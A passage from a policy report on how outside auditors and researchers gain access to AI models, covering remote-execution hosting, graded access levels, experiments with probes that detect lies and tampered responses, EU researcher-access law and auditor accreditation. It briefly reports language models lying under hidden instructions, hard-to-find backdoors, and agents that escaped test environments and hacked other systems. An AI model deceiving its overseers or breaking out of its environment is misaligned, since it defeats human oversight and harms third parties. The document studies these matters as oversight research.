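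NDIF's director, Bau (2024), argued in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that the same method could work for closed models. The paper proposed a network of hosts, some with strong protection against theft and some run by neutral third parties. The main protection would be a cap on outgoing data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If all users together could take out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 200 days, which would give the host a good chance of noticing the theft.

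Researchers in the Ansbach pilot already found downloads of activation data slow, and a strict cap would slow honest users further. They can avoid some of the delay by running the calculation on the host and downloading only a summary. A cap also can't stop people from learning a model's secrets from small outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who worked out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gave to words.

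Remote execution also protects the developer better than it protects the auditor. Whoever runs the host receives the auditor's code and prompts, so a company that hosts the test of its own model can learn what the auditor is looking for. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider double-blind testing, which hides the tests as well as the weights, the ideal. They write that secure testing methods are known to be possible but that companies have put few of them into practice. Google's double-blind trial of August 2026 was an early exception. Some of the tools are still awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer that protect data while it is in use, need all parties online at the same time.

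A neutral host could hide the auditor's methods from the company without any cryptography, but the company would have to give the host its model weights. Most companies would probably refuse to do this for their best models. Auditors of closed models are therefore more likely to use an NNsight-style interface on the company's own server, with some technical means of hiding their tests from the company.

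### What each level of access adds

Companies, evaluators and regulators often disagree about access partly because they lack common terms for it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time, and includes everything in the level below. They use "grey-box" for access between black-box and white-box.

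| Level | What evaluators get | What it adds in rigour | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safeguards; basic facts about training and details of the safety filters; at least 20 working days | Finds obvious dangers before release | Little about the model's design, but a dishonest tester could misuse a version without safeguards |
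| AL2: grey-box | Word probabilities, further training on the evaluator's own data, and the responses of safety filters; the methods of the company's own tests | Gives more precise results from fewer samples and can draw out hidden abilities | The model's size and design; ways around the safeguards |
| AL3: white-box | Activations and gradients (the signals that guide training), with the ability to change the model's internal states; full internal test reports and details of the training data; more than 20 working days | Can uncover behaviour that questions and answers miss entirely | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even weights; how the company selects its data |

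They would match the access level to the model's risk. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They think companies can already provide AL2, because an interface on the developer's own server can supply most of that access without moving the weights.

In early 2026, the access auditors actually had fell well short of this. Some outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had tested a closed model with white-box access. OpenAI's programme of November 2026, in which Goodfire would analyse models' internal workings, goes somewhat further.

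The levels are based on published research, company reports and discussions with experts, and most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. The levels also don't account for computing power. An NGO with full AL3 access that could afford only a few hundred queries might learn less than a well-funded laboratory with AL1.

### Three audits with different amounts of everything

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying three things at once: how far inside a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing capacity it had. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learns one audit task from labelled examples. They measured a probe's computing capacity by its number of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns.

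| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer swap the model's response for another? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
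| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | From a single query up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

They ran each combination 64 times with different random starting conditions, because a small probe can do well or badly by luck. They gave the probes the hidden layers, which lie between a model's input and its output, in order from the output inwards.

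The fairness audit estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If the classifier gives one group an average approval score of 0.60 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained their classifiers on artificial data, rewarding or penalising the gap so that it would vary widely across classifiers.

Access to the classifiers' internals helped little here, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Internals added little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

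The manipulation audit gave almost the opposite result. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant and the developer wants to hide the rejection. The developer could send the auditor the model's response to a similar applicant it accepted. Goyal and colleagues built their false responses this way, choosing the closest input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

Each probe's score measures how well it separates false responses from honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the probe ranks every false response above every honest one. Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle one added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helps because it still carries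 information about the real input. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data improved the scores little.

These gains bring the average score to only about 0.7 with full access, though the average includes very small probes and very few queries. An auditor would want a higher score before accusing a developer of fraud. A simpler defence is to have a host that both sides trust run the auditor's queries. The developer then cannot swap the response, and the auditor only has to establish that the host loaded the right model.

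For the lie-detection audit, Goyal and colleagues used existing records of four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In some conversations, hidden instructions told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

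Most of the gain from hidden layers came from the one nearest the output, which raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17 when the probe had no hidden layers and by about 0.06 when it had them. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In one kind, a model denied knowing an answer after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer under the same kind of pressure, and in a third, it claimed the opposite of its usual self-description. With full access and the most data, probes scored 0.99 on average on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the new ones. For Llama and Mistral, scores on wrong answers under pressure fell to about 0.5. Training on more transcripts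 usually made the probes slightly worse on new lies, and more access had the same effect for some kinds of lies, probably because the probes learned details specific to the original setting.

An auditor with full access to a model's internals could still build a lie detector that looks nearly perfect in testing but fails in use. Training it on a wider variety of lies would probably help more than deeper access to the model. A shared facility could collect such examples more easily than any one group.

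### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor with less of one can reach the same quality by having more of the other. In the lie-detection audit, the average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. On average, thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer, and for Mistral it did so fully. The best result, 0.98, required both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts.

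This finding suggests that a group refused access to a model's internals could accept black-box access for a fairness audit and lose very little, provided it negotiates a higher query limit. That would not work for the manipulation audit, where the auditor learns nothing from predictions, however many it collects. A company might also cite the finding to offer more queries in place of internals that an audit needs, so auditors should know which kind of access their audit requires before they negotiate.

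Charnock and colleagues had written in January that the different kinds of access (to the model, to information and to time) "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example was hidden backdoors, which are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues did not trade any of these three for another, so the two papers conflict less than the quotation suggests. The manipulation result also supports Charnock and colleagues' general point that some problems can't be seen from outside. They do accept, though, that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because word probabilities give steadier results from fewer samples.

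The exchange rates may not hold in real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, far simpler than any product an auditor would examine. The third used language models of realistic size, but the lies came from a benchmark and concerned only one type of audit. All the auditors were trained probes. People who evaluate dangerous abilities also write new tasks, retrain the model and follow up odd answers, and the experiments covered none of this. The experiments also didn't test access to weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with both found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

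The curves that show which combinations are equally good also have a statistical problem. They plot the best of the 64 runs at each setting, chosen by its score on the test data. Picking the best run inflates the scores through luck, especially at settings where results vary most, just as it does when a developer publishes the best of many Chatbot Arena scores. Goyal and colleagues also report averages, which are the safer guide. However, a better probe might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor can achieve.

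### Matching access to the audit

Under Ostrom's second principle, limits on use suit the resource and local conditions. Farmers in Valencia, for example, took the water their crops needed. Access to AI models currently depends much more on who is asking than on what they need. Even the small Ansbach pilot selected people partly for their expertise.

The experiments support grading access by the audit task instead. An NGO testing whether a model discriminates between loan applicants would get black-box access and a generous number of queries, as would a famous laboratory with the same question. If the NGO then wanted to study lying, it would get activations from the layer nearest the output. This would also reduce the risk of leaks, because nobody would receive the deeper layers on status alone. NNsight's original graph design suits such a rule, since each request lists the points in the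 model that it touches, and a host could refuse access to any point the user isn't permitted to use.

Setting the grades would be difficult. Bengio and colleagues list which access suits which evaluation as an open problem, and the answer also varies between models. With only the reply text, lie detection scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma would give Mistral's auditors too little access. A facility that hosts open models has every level of access to them, so it could run such comparisons in advance. Its users could contribute the results to the pool. This would give more weight than NDIF does to the other half of Ostrom's principle, that benefits should match contributions. Closed models may still behave differently, so a group would need a way to show that the access it was first granted was too shallow.

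Granting access by task works badly for exploratory research, because a group looking for unknown problems can't say in advance which layers it needs. Some groups might also name a task just to get the access that comes with it. And the facility still has to consider who the user is, since a group with careless security is a risk whatever it is studying. But it can check how a group handles data regardless of how well known the group is, and a small NGO that does all its work on the host and downloads only summaries may be safer than a large laboratory.

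Who decides which grade of access an audit gets also matters. OpenAI's embedded evaluators already receive resources according to what each assessment needs, but OpenAI controls those resources. If a company alone decides that an audit needs only black-box access, grading by task gives it a respectable reason to refuse deeper access. A published schedule, which users help to write and can challenge with their own results, would make that refusal harder.

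## Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act: a legal right of access

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a public authority rather than the company decides which outside researchers may see the internal data of the largest online platforms, and on what terms. Both universities and NGOs can apply. The rules are unusually detailed, but by mid-September 2026 no authority had approved an application.

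### What the law replaced

Before the Act, researchers depended on schemes the platforms ran themselves. Social Science One began in 2018 as a partnership between Facebook and academics, led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Independent academics would choose the projects, foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data without approving the papers. But nobody could force Facebook to supply the data. It released the main dataset, on links people had shared, only in February 2020, after the funders threatened to withdraw. In 2021 a researcher noticed that the figures did not match others from Facebook, and the company admitted that it had left out about half of its US users.

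CrowdTangle was a tool that showed how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let newsrooms and researchers use it for free. Its data sometimes embarrassed the company, for example by showing which political posts did best. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, closed the tool in August 2024. It offered academics and non-profit researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which may well hold more data but is open to fewer people and excludes most journalists. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, said CrowdTangle had covered only a fraction of the company's public data.

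Social Science One had protected the choice of projects and the freedom to publish, both of which evaluators were still negotiating with AI companies in 2026. It failed because Facebook controlled the supply of data. Article 40 therefore makes supplying data a legal duty.

### Who can apply

The duty falls on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers may use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children, public health or fundamental rights, and the measures that companies take against those risks. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists seven conditions for becoming a "vetted researcher". Applicants must show that they:

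1. belong to a research organisation
2. are independent from commercial interests
3. have disclosed who funds the research
4. can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data
5. need this data, for the time requested, to produce useful results
6. will use it only to study systemic risks or measures against them
7. will publish their results free of charge.

The first condition is the hardest for NGOs to meet. Article 40 takes its definition of a research organisation from EU copyright law, which covers universities, research institutes and any other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. The body must also be non-profit, put all its profits back into research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Most campaigning NGOs would not qualify, because research is not their primary goal.

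*DSA Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, relaxes this by allowing the term "research organisations" to cover civil society bodies that conduct scientific research mainly to support their public interest mission. An NGO that studies election advertising to campaign against abuses could qualify under that wording. The Center for User Rights, a German civil liberties project, also reads the Act as open to such groups. But the recital uses the word "may", and recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding, so national authorities have some discretion.

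NGO staff may have another way to qualify for access. The detailed rules are in a piece of secondary law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). Under these rules, researchers can prove affiliation with an employment contract or any other form of legal association with a research organisation. Staff of a small NGO might therefore qualify through a formal link with a university, or with a shared facility that was itself a research organisation.

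### From application to data

Each EU country has a national regulator for the Act, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment, or directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator in the platform's country always makes the final decision. This is often Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in autumn 2025, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

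| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The coordinator refuses, with reasons, or sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data | 80 working days, or longer if the coordinator explains why |
| Objection | The company may ask for changes and must propose an alternative | 15 days |
| Ruling | The coordinator accepts or rejects the changes | 15 days |
| Mediation | The company may ask for a mediator, at its own expense; the coordinator may decline | 5 working days to ask, 20 to begin, 40 to finish |

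If every step took the full time allowed, the procedure would last about 33 weeks, not counting extensions or court cases. That is tolerable for a two-year academic project but much too slow for testing an AI model before release, or for an NGO that wants to study an election campaign already under way.

A company can ask for changes to a data request only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if providing it would create significant weaknesses in the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The European Commission adds that commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, for example by adding security requirements, but don't automatically justify a refusal. When METR worked at Anthropic, Anthropic decided which evidence was too sensitive to publish. Under Article 40, a company makes its case for secrecy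 to a public body, which may consult independent experts before it decides.

The coordinator also chooses the form of access. It may require the company to send the data to the researchers, or it may require the researchers to work in a secure processing environment, run by the company or a third party, without being sent the data. The operator of such an environment must give each researcher an individual identity, log their access and supply enough computing power for the project. The computing power matters to poorer groups, because access is worth little to an NGO that can't afford to analyse the data. Companies also can't restrict the use of standard analytical software unless the coordinator's request mentions the restriction.

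Mediation is less even-handed, because only the company can ask for it, and only over the coordinator's decision on its objection. The coordinator decides whether to invite the researcher to take part. If the talks fail, the coordinator's decision stands, though the company can still go to court. The delegated act offers no mediation to a researcher whose application the coordinator has refused.

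Researchers must publish their results as a condition of access, which is the reverse of the usual position for an evaluator inside an AI company. This duty is subject to the rights of the platform's users, including data protection, and Article 40 gives companies no right to approve the results. However, when the coordinator sets the terms of access, it takes into account any non-disclosure agreement that the researcher and the company have proposed. A broad agreement could restrict what researchers may say about the company's systems, and the extent of that restriction depends largely on how strictly coordinators read these clauses.

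Once researchers have access, the company can't end it on its own. It can report a suspected problem to the coordinator, which investigates and ends the access if the researchers no longer meet the seven conditions. Before ending access, the coordinator must tell the researchers what it has found and let them respond. An AI company that suspects an outside researcher of misuse can close the researcher's account without such a hearing.

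### The lighter right to public data

Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right of access to data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts and their reaction counts. Researchers need this right because they can't study millions of posts by reading them one at a time. They must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and need, but they don't have to belong to a research organisation. The text expressly includes people from non-profit bodies, and AlgorithmWatch (2025), an NGO that has written a guide for applicants, points out that they need not be based in the EU. An NGO in Nairobi could use this right to study risks in Europe, but not the same platform's effects in Kenya.

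These researchers apply to the platform, which judges whether they qualify. No regulator vets them in advance, so much of the control returns to the company. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted*, civil society groups could not systematically monitor public debate on all the relevant platforms during the 2024 European elections.

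Approval rates differ widely between companies. In a tracker of applications reported by Too Long Didn't Read, TikTok had approved 11 of 13 and X had rejected 11 of 23. These are small numbers from people who chose to report, and one of the researchers involved thinks the true rejection rate is higher. TikTok itself reported 130 approvals in the EU in half a year, and said its daily quota let researchers retrieve up to 100,000 video and comment records.

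NGOs can qualify for public data more easily than for internal data, but they have to persuade the company they want to study. For internal data, they deal with a regulator instead and need the same kind of paperwork as a university.

### Forty-nine applications

Researchers could first apply for internal data on 28 October 2025. One group applied that day, through the Dutch coordinator, for data from TikTok. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot on how to run the procedure. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, around 80 working days later, and found that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The group recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that it had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, had written too little about their commercial independence and had not shown that they could meet the security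 requirements.

This is only one application, made on the first day, when applicants had little way of knowing what the regulator wanted. Still, if people who had helped rehearse the procedure failed most of it, a small NGO applying for the first time would probably struggle too.

Researchers have applied for data far less often than a survey by the Irish regulator indicated they would. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's summary of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 103 researchers planned 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. The European Commission reported that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the start. Some shortfall was likely, because stating a plan in a survey takes much less effort than applying. But a gap this large suggests that the work of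 applying put people off, or that many were waiting to see whether anybody succeeded.

By the following autumn, coordinators had not approved a single application for internal data, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said at a conference in Hamburg on 16 September. Bruns (2026) published notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*. The ordinary deadline of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications by then, so each applicant must have received a refusal, withdrawn or waited longer than that. Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

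She also said applicants must prepare a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to personal data, and access controls that meet international security standards. A study of three platforms requires three applications. Weller described the route as open only to researchers at academic institutions. That is narrower than the recital on civil society, but it may reflect who can manage the work.

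The scarce resource in this scheme is therefore the regulator's time. Copying a dataset for a second group takes nothing from the first, but time officials spend on one application is unavailable for others. Publishing decisions can reduce the workload by giving later applicants successful examples to follow. Coordinators must post an overview of every request they send to a company, including the terms of access, but no applications had been approved, so there were no such examples.

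### The fine on X

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists cases against four companies, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to public data. AliExpress settled its case in June 2025 with binding commitments. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. Only the case against X had led to a fine by the end of 2025.

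The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first penalty under the Act. One of the three breaches was restricting researchers: X's terms of service barred them from collecting public data themselves, such as by scraping, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two concerned X's paid blue ticks and its advertising archive, so only part of the fine was for restricting researchers. A committee of the US House of Representatives later made the text of the decision public, and the committee's Republican majority called it a "secret censorship ruling". Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes that the decision limits how platforms can restrict researchers.

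The fine shows that the right to public data has some force, unlike any of the voluntary schemes. But it came seventeen months after the Commission's preliminary findings against X and did nothing directly for any particular researcher. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, people refused by a platform can report this to the Commission, which uses such reports to look for systematic breaches but gives no opinion on individual cases. None of these four cases tested the right to internal data.

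### What the law covers in AI

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Act has no category for chatbots. The Commission treats ChatGPT as a hybrid because it both searches the web and generates answers, according to CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so applications for its data will go to the Irish regulator, which already handles most other applications.

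Researchers could then request data that evaluators have so far seen only at OpenAI's invitation. The delegated act's examples include results of pre-release tests of new features, records of changes to moderation systems, and archives of moderated content. A vetted group might ask how OpenAI tested a feature that answers questions about voting, or which answers its filters had blocked.

The public-data right will probably yield less, because normally only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer, while thousands of people can see a post on a social network. An NGO that wanted to put ten thousand test questions to ChatGPT would still depend on OpenAI's terms of service, unless a regulator or court decided that the answers count as publicly accessible data.

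The delegated act's examples do not mention model weights or activations. The list is open-ended, though, and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data". She argues that platforms take advantage of this by reading the word narrowly, as predefined and anonymised sets of figures. An applicant could read it broadly and ask to run an experiment on a model's activations inside a secure environment. OpenAI would object that this endangered its trade secrets, and the coordinator would have to decide whether the research needed that much access. Such a request would be a weak basis for building a facility. Regulators have a clearer power than researchers here, because a company must explain to them how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

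The purpose of the research also has to fit the Act, which names bias, election advice and harm to children as systemic risks. A study of whether a model hides its aims from its developers would need a more strained argument, perhaps about public security. The Act covers ChatGPT as a service with European users, so it would not cover a model that OpenAI used only internally, like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission separate powers over the companies that make such models.

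### How the scheme compares with a commons

The scheme meets Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, better than company-run access does. The Act specifies the services covered, the conditions of entry and the permitted purpose, and researchers get access for one project at a time. The principle also requires clear limits on the resource itself, and the scheme is vaguer about which data exist. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Applicants have to guess what data a company has before they can explain why they need it.

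The layers of enforcement are also strong, at least on paper. A home coordinator can help its own researchers, the coordinator in the company's country makes a binding request, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules. In Ostrom's nested systems, however, the lower bodies made most of their own decisions. Here the home coordinators can only advise, and most applications end up in one queue in Dublin. This was presumably meant to give each company a single regulator, but a staff shortage there delays research on most of the large platforms.

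Enforcement against companies escalates from requests for information to an investigation, preliminary findings and then a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, with daily penalties if the company still doesn't comply (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company can stop the process by agreeing to binding commitments, as AliExpress did. Much like the warnings in the irrigation communities, these steps give a company several chances to change course before it pays anything.

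Article 40 has no such scale for researchers. If they stop meeting the conditions, it provides only for the coordinator to end their access. They can explain themselves at a hearing first, and a sensible coordinator might let them correct a minor fault. But the text includes no warning, short suspension or reduced access for a group that, say, reports a new funder late. A shared facility would need to write those steps into its own rules.

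Whoever runs the secure environment monitors the researchers who use it. If the platform runs it, the company keeps logs on the people investigating it and can learn what they are looking for. The delegated act allows a third party to run the environment instead. A facility run by universities and NGOs could apply for that role, and its auditors would then answer to its users, the feature most closely associated with success in the field studies. The facility could also prepare one set of security documents for all its members, whereas each NGO now has to produce its own.

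Researchers can comment on the scheme's rules but have no vote on them, so in Schlager and Ostrom's terms they are authorised users, like the Alaskan salmon fishers. The Commission consulted widely before it wrote the delegated act, and received 133 contributions to its call for evidence in 2023. In *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, it also announced a call for evidence for its evaluation of the whole Act, which researchers can use to ask for a route of appeal or faster decisions.

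Depending on a regulator is much better for researchers than depending on a company, because a regulator must give reasons and has no product to protect. It may also be unavoidable where the law compels a private firm to open its files, since a court would hardly let the people who want the data decide who gets it. The case for giving researchers a vote is stronger on the routine questions that Article 40 leaves to officials, such as which applications to read first when there are too many and what security is adequate for a group of four people.

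## Accredited auditors and public regulators: enforcement in layers

Under Article 40, one regulator vets the researchers, rules on the company's objections and decides when access ends. Several American proposals for checking AI companies would divide this work among private auditors who examine a company, an accreditor who checks the auditors, and a government with power over both. Of Ostrom's principles, the eighth, nested enterprises, is the closest to this arrangement, though the field evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for accountable monitors.

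### A clearinghouse for audits

One design for such a system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo from September 28. It makes four recommendations:

- a federal clearinghouse that gives the government direct oversight of AI audit firms
- formal accreditation, with minimum standards that a firm must meet before it can audit
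- an industry fee, which companies opt into, to pay for audits and help new firms start
- neutral assignment, so that the clearinghouse decides which firm audits which developer

Accreditation would help buyers who cannot judge an auditor's competence. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that he would build accreditation first.

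Assigning auditors neutrally goes further than the rules for financial audits. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of public companies, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Licensing alone did not ensure honest audits at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, was a licensed firm.

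Who chooses the auditor matters because a developer can punish an unfavourable report by hiring another firm. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million per audit, and a developer rehires it 90% of the time after a favourable report but 40% of the time after a damaging one. An honest bad report then costs the auditor $500,000 in expected fees the following year. If the clearinghouse instead picks at random from ten accredited firms, each has a 10% chance of getting the next audit regardless of what it reported, so a bad report no longer reduces its expected fees.

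Assigning auditors does not remove other rewards for leniency. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, overlooks pending job offers and past consulting, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. These would deal with most job offers, but donors' stakes would need a separate disclosure rule.

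The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the design. A developer with something to hide could stay out, and a large one that had joined could threaten to leave if audits became too demanding, which would worry every audit firm that the fund pays. Developers therefore need a strong reason to join and stay. Brundage and colleagues suggest one by recommending that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. A legal duty to undergo an audit would be a stronger reason still, provided that the audit had to be done by an accredited and neutrally assigned auditor.

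Under other proposals, the state would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still choose who judges them. It recommends compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. This would give insurers a good reason to examine harms that lead to claims. But their losses would stop at the policy limit, and harms that nobody can sue over would cost them nothing, so they would have less reason to look closely at the largest disasters or at damage spread thinly over many people.

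### One breach on its way up

Suppose a developer's published policy is to test every new model's hacking ability before staff start using it. An auditor reading the company's internal logs finds that staff used one model for three weeks before anybody tested it.

The auditor can read the logs, interview the staff and establish what happened better than anyone above it. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and the full report would go to the board and sometimes to a regulator. But the auditor cannot make the company change anything, and it may play down the breach. This firm, for example, might describe the three weeks as a delay in paperwork because it hopes for later work from the developer.

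An accreditor can compare the report with the firm's working papers and with other firms' audits, so it may notice that this firm's reports are always mild. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. With the clearinghouse in place, a firm that lost its accreditation would also lose its assignments from every participating developer. The accreditor could also tighten the standard so that no other firm could use the same description. Although it can punish the firm for hiding the breach, it has no power to punish the developer that committed it.

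That takes a regulator, which can demand the company's records, order it to stop using the model and fine it. The regulator can also correct the accreditor. In Brundage and colleagues' plan, the government gives final approval to the accreditor's standards, so it could reject any that were too low.

Each layer has more power than the one below it and less direct knowledge of the company. If the auditor misses the logs, the upper layers may never learn that there is anything to investigate. Valencia's irrigators also had layers of enforcement, but the farmers elected the syndics who judged their disputes. In the clearinghouse design, the government oversees the auditors and the industry pays them, while outside researchers and the public that relies on the results have no comparable vote. The design follows Ostrom's principle in layering enforcement but provides much less self-government.

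### Laws that could supply the upper layers

Illinois has the clearest audit duty. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The act requires annual third-party audits of safety practices for frontier models, according to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). It is the first state law of its kind, and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

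Bramwell's (2026) column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* objects that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. When the statute was signed, that profession had about eighteen months to form before 2028. If no accreditor is working by then, developers will probably hire whoever offers the service.

California and New York ask for less. Their laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. NGOs can still compare the promises in a published framework with a model's behaviour.

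*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take eighteen months to begin.

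Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

The first serious use of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing a December 4 Bloomberg report, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to an October article in The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission could act on a model on sale but might be unable to act on a more dangerous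 one still being tested.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main power | Who examines the company | Way in for an NGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Proposal | Accredits and assigns auditors | Accredited audit firms | Become an accredited auditor |
| Illinois Act | Law; audits from 2028 | Requires a yearly audit | Independent auditors | Qualify as an auditor or work for one |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Blocks dangerous models | Commerce Department regulator | The main powers go to officials |
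| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approves models before release | Commerce Department regulator | The main powers go to officials |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Places evaluators inside companies | Government evaluators | The main powers go to officials |
| EU AI Act | Powers in force | Evaluates, restricts and fines | The Commission or its experts | Serve as an appointed expert |

The Illinois and clearinghouse schemes mainly create work for professional auditors. An NGO or university could serve the Commission as an expert, but it would then answer the Commission's questions instead of its own. Article 40 gives researchers the right to propose their own studies, but none of these schemes has an equivalent among its main features.

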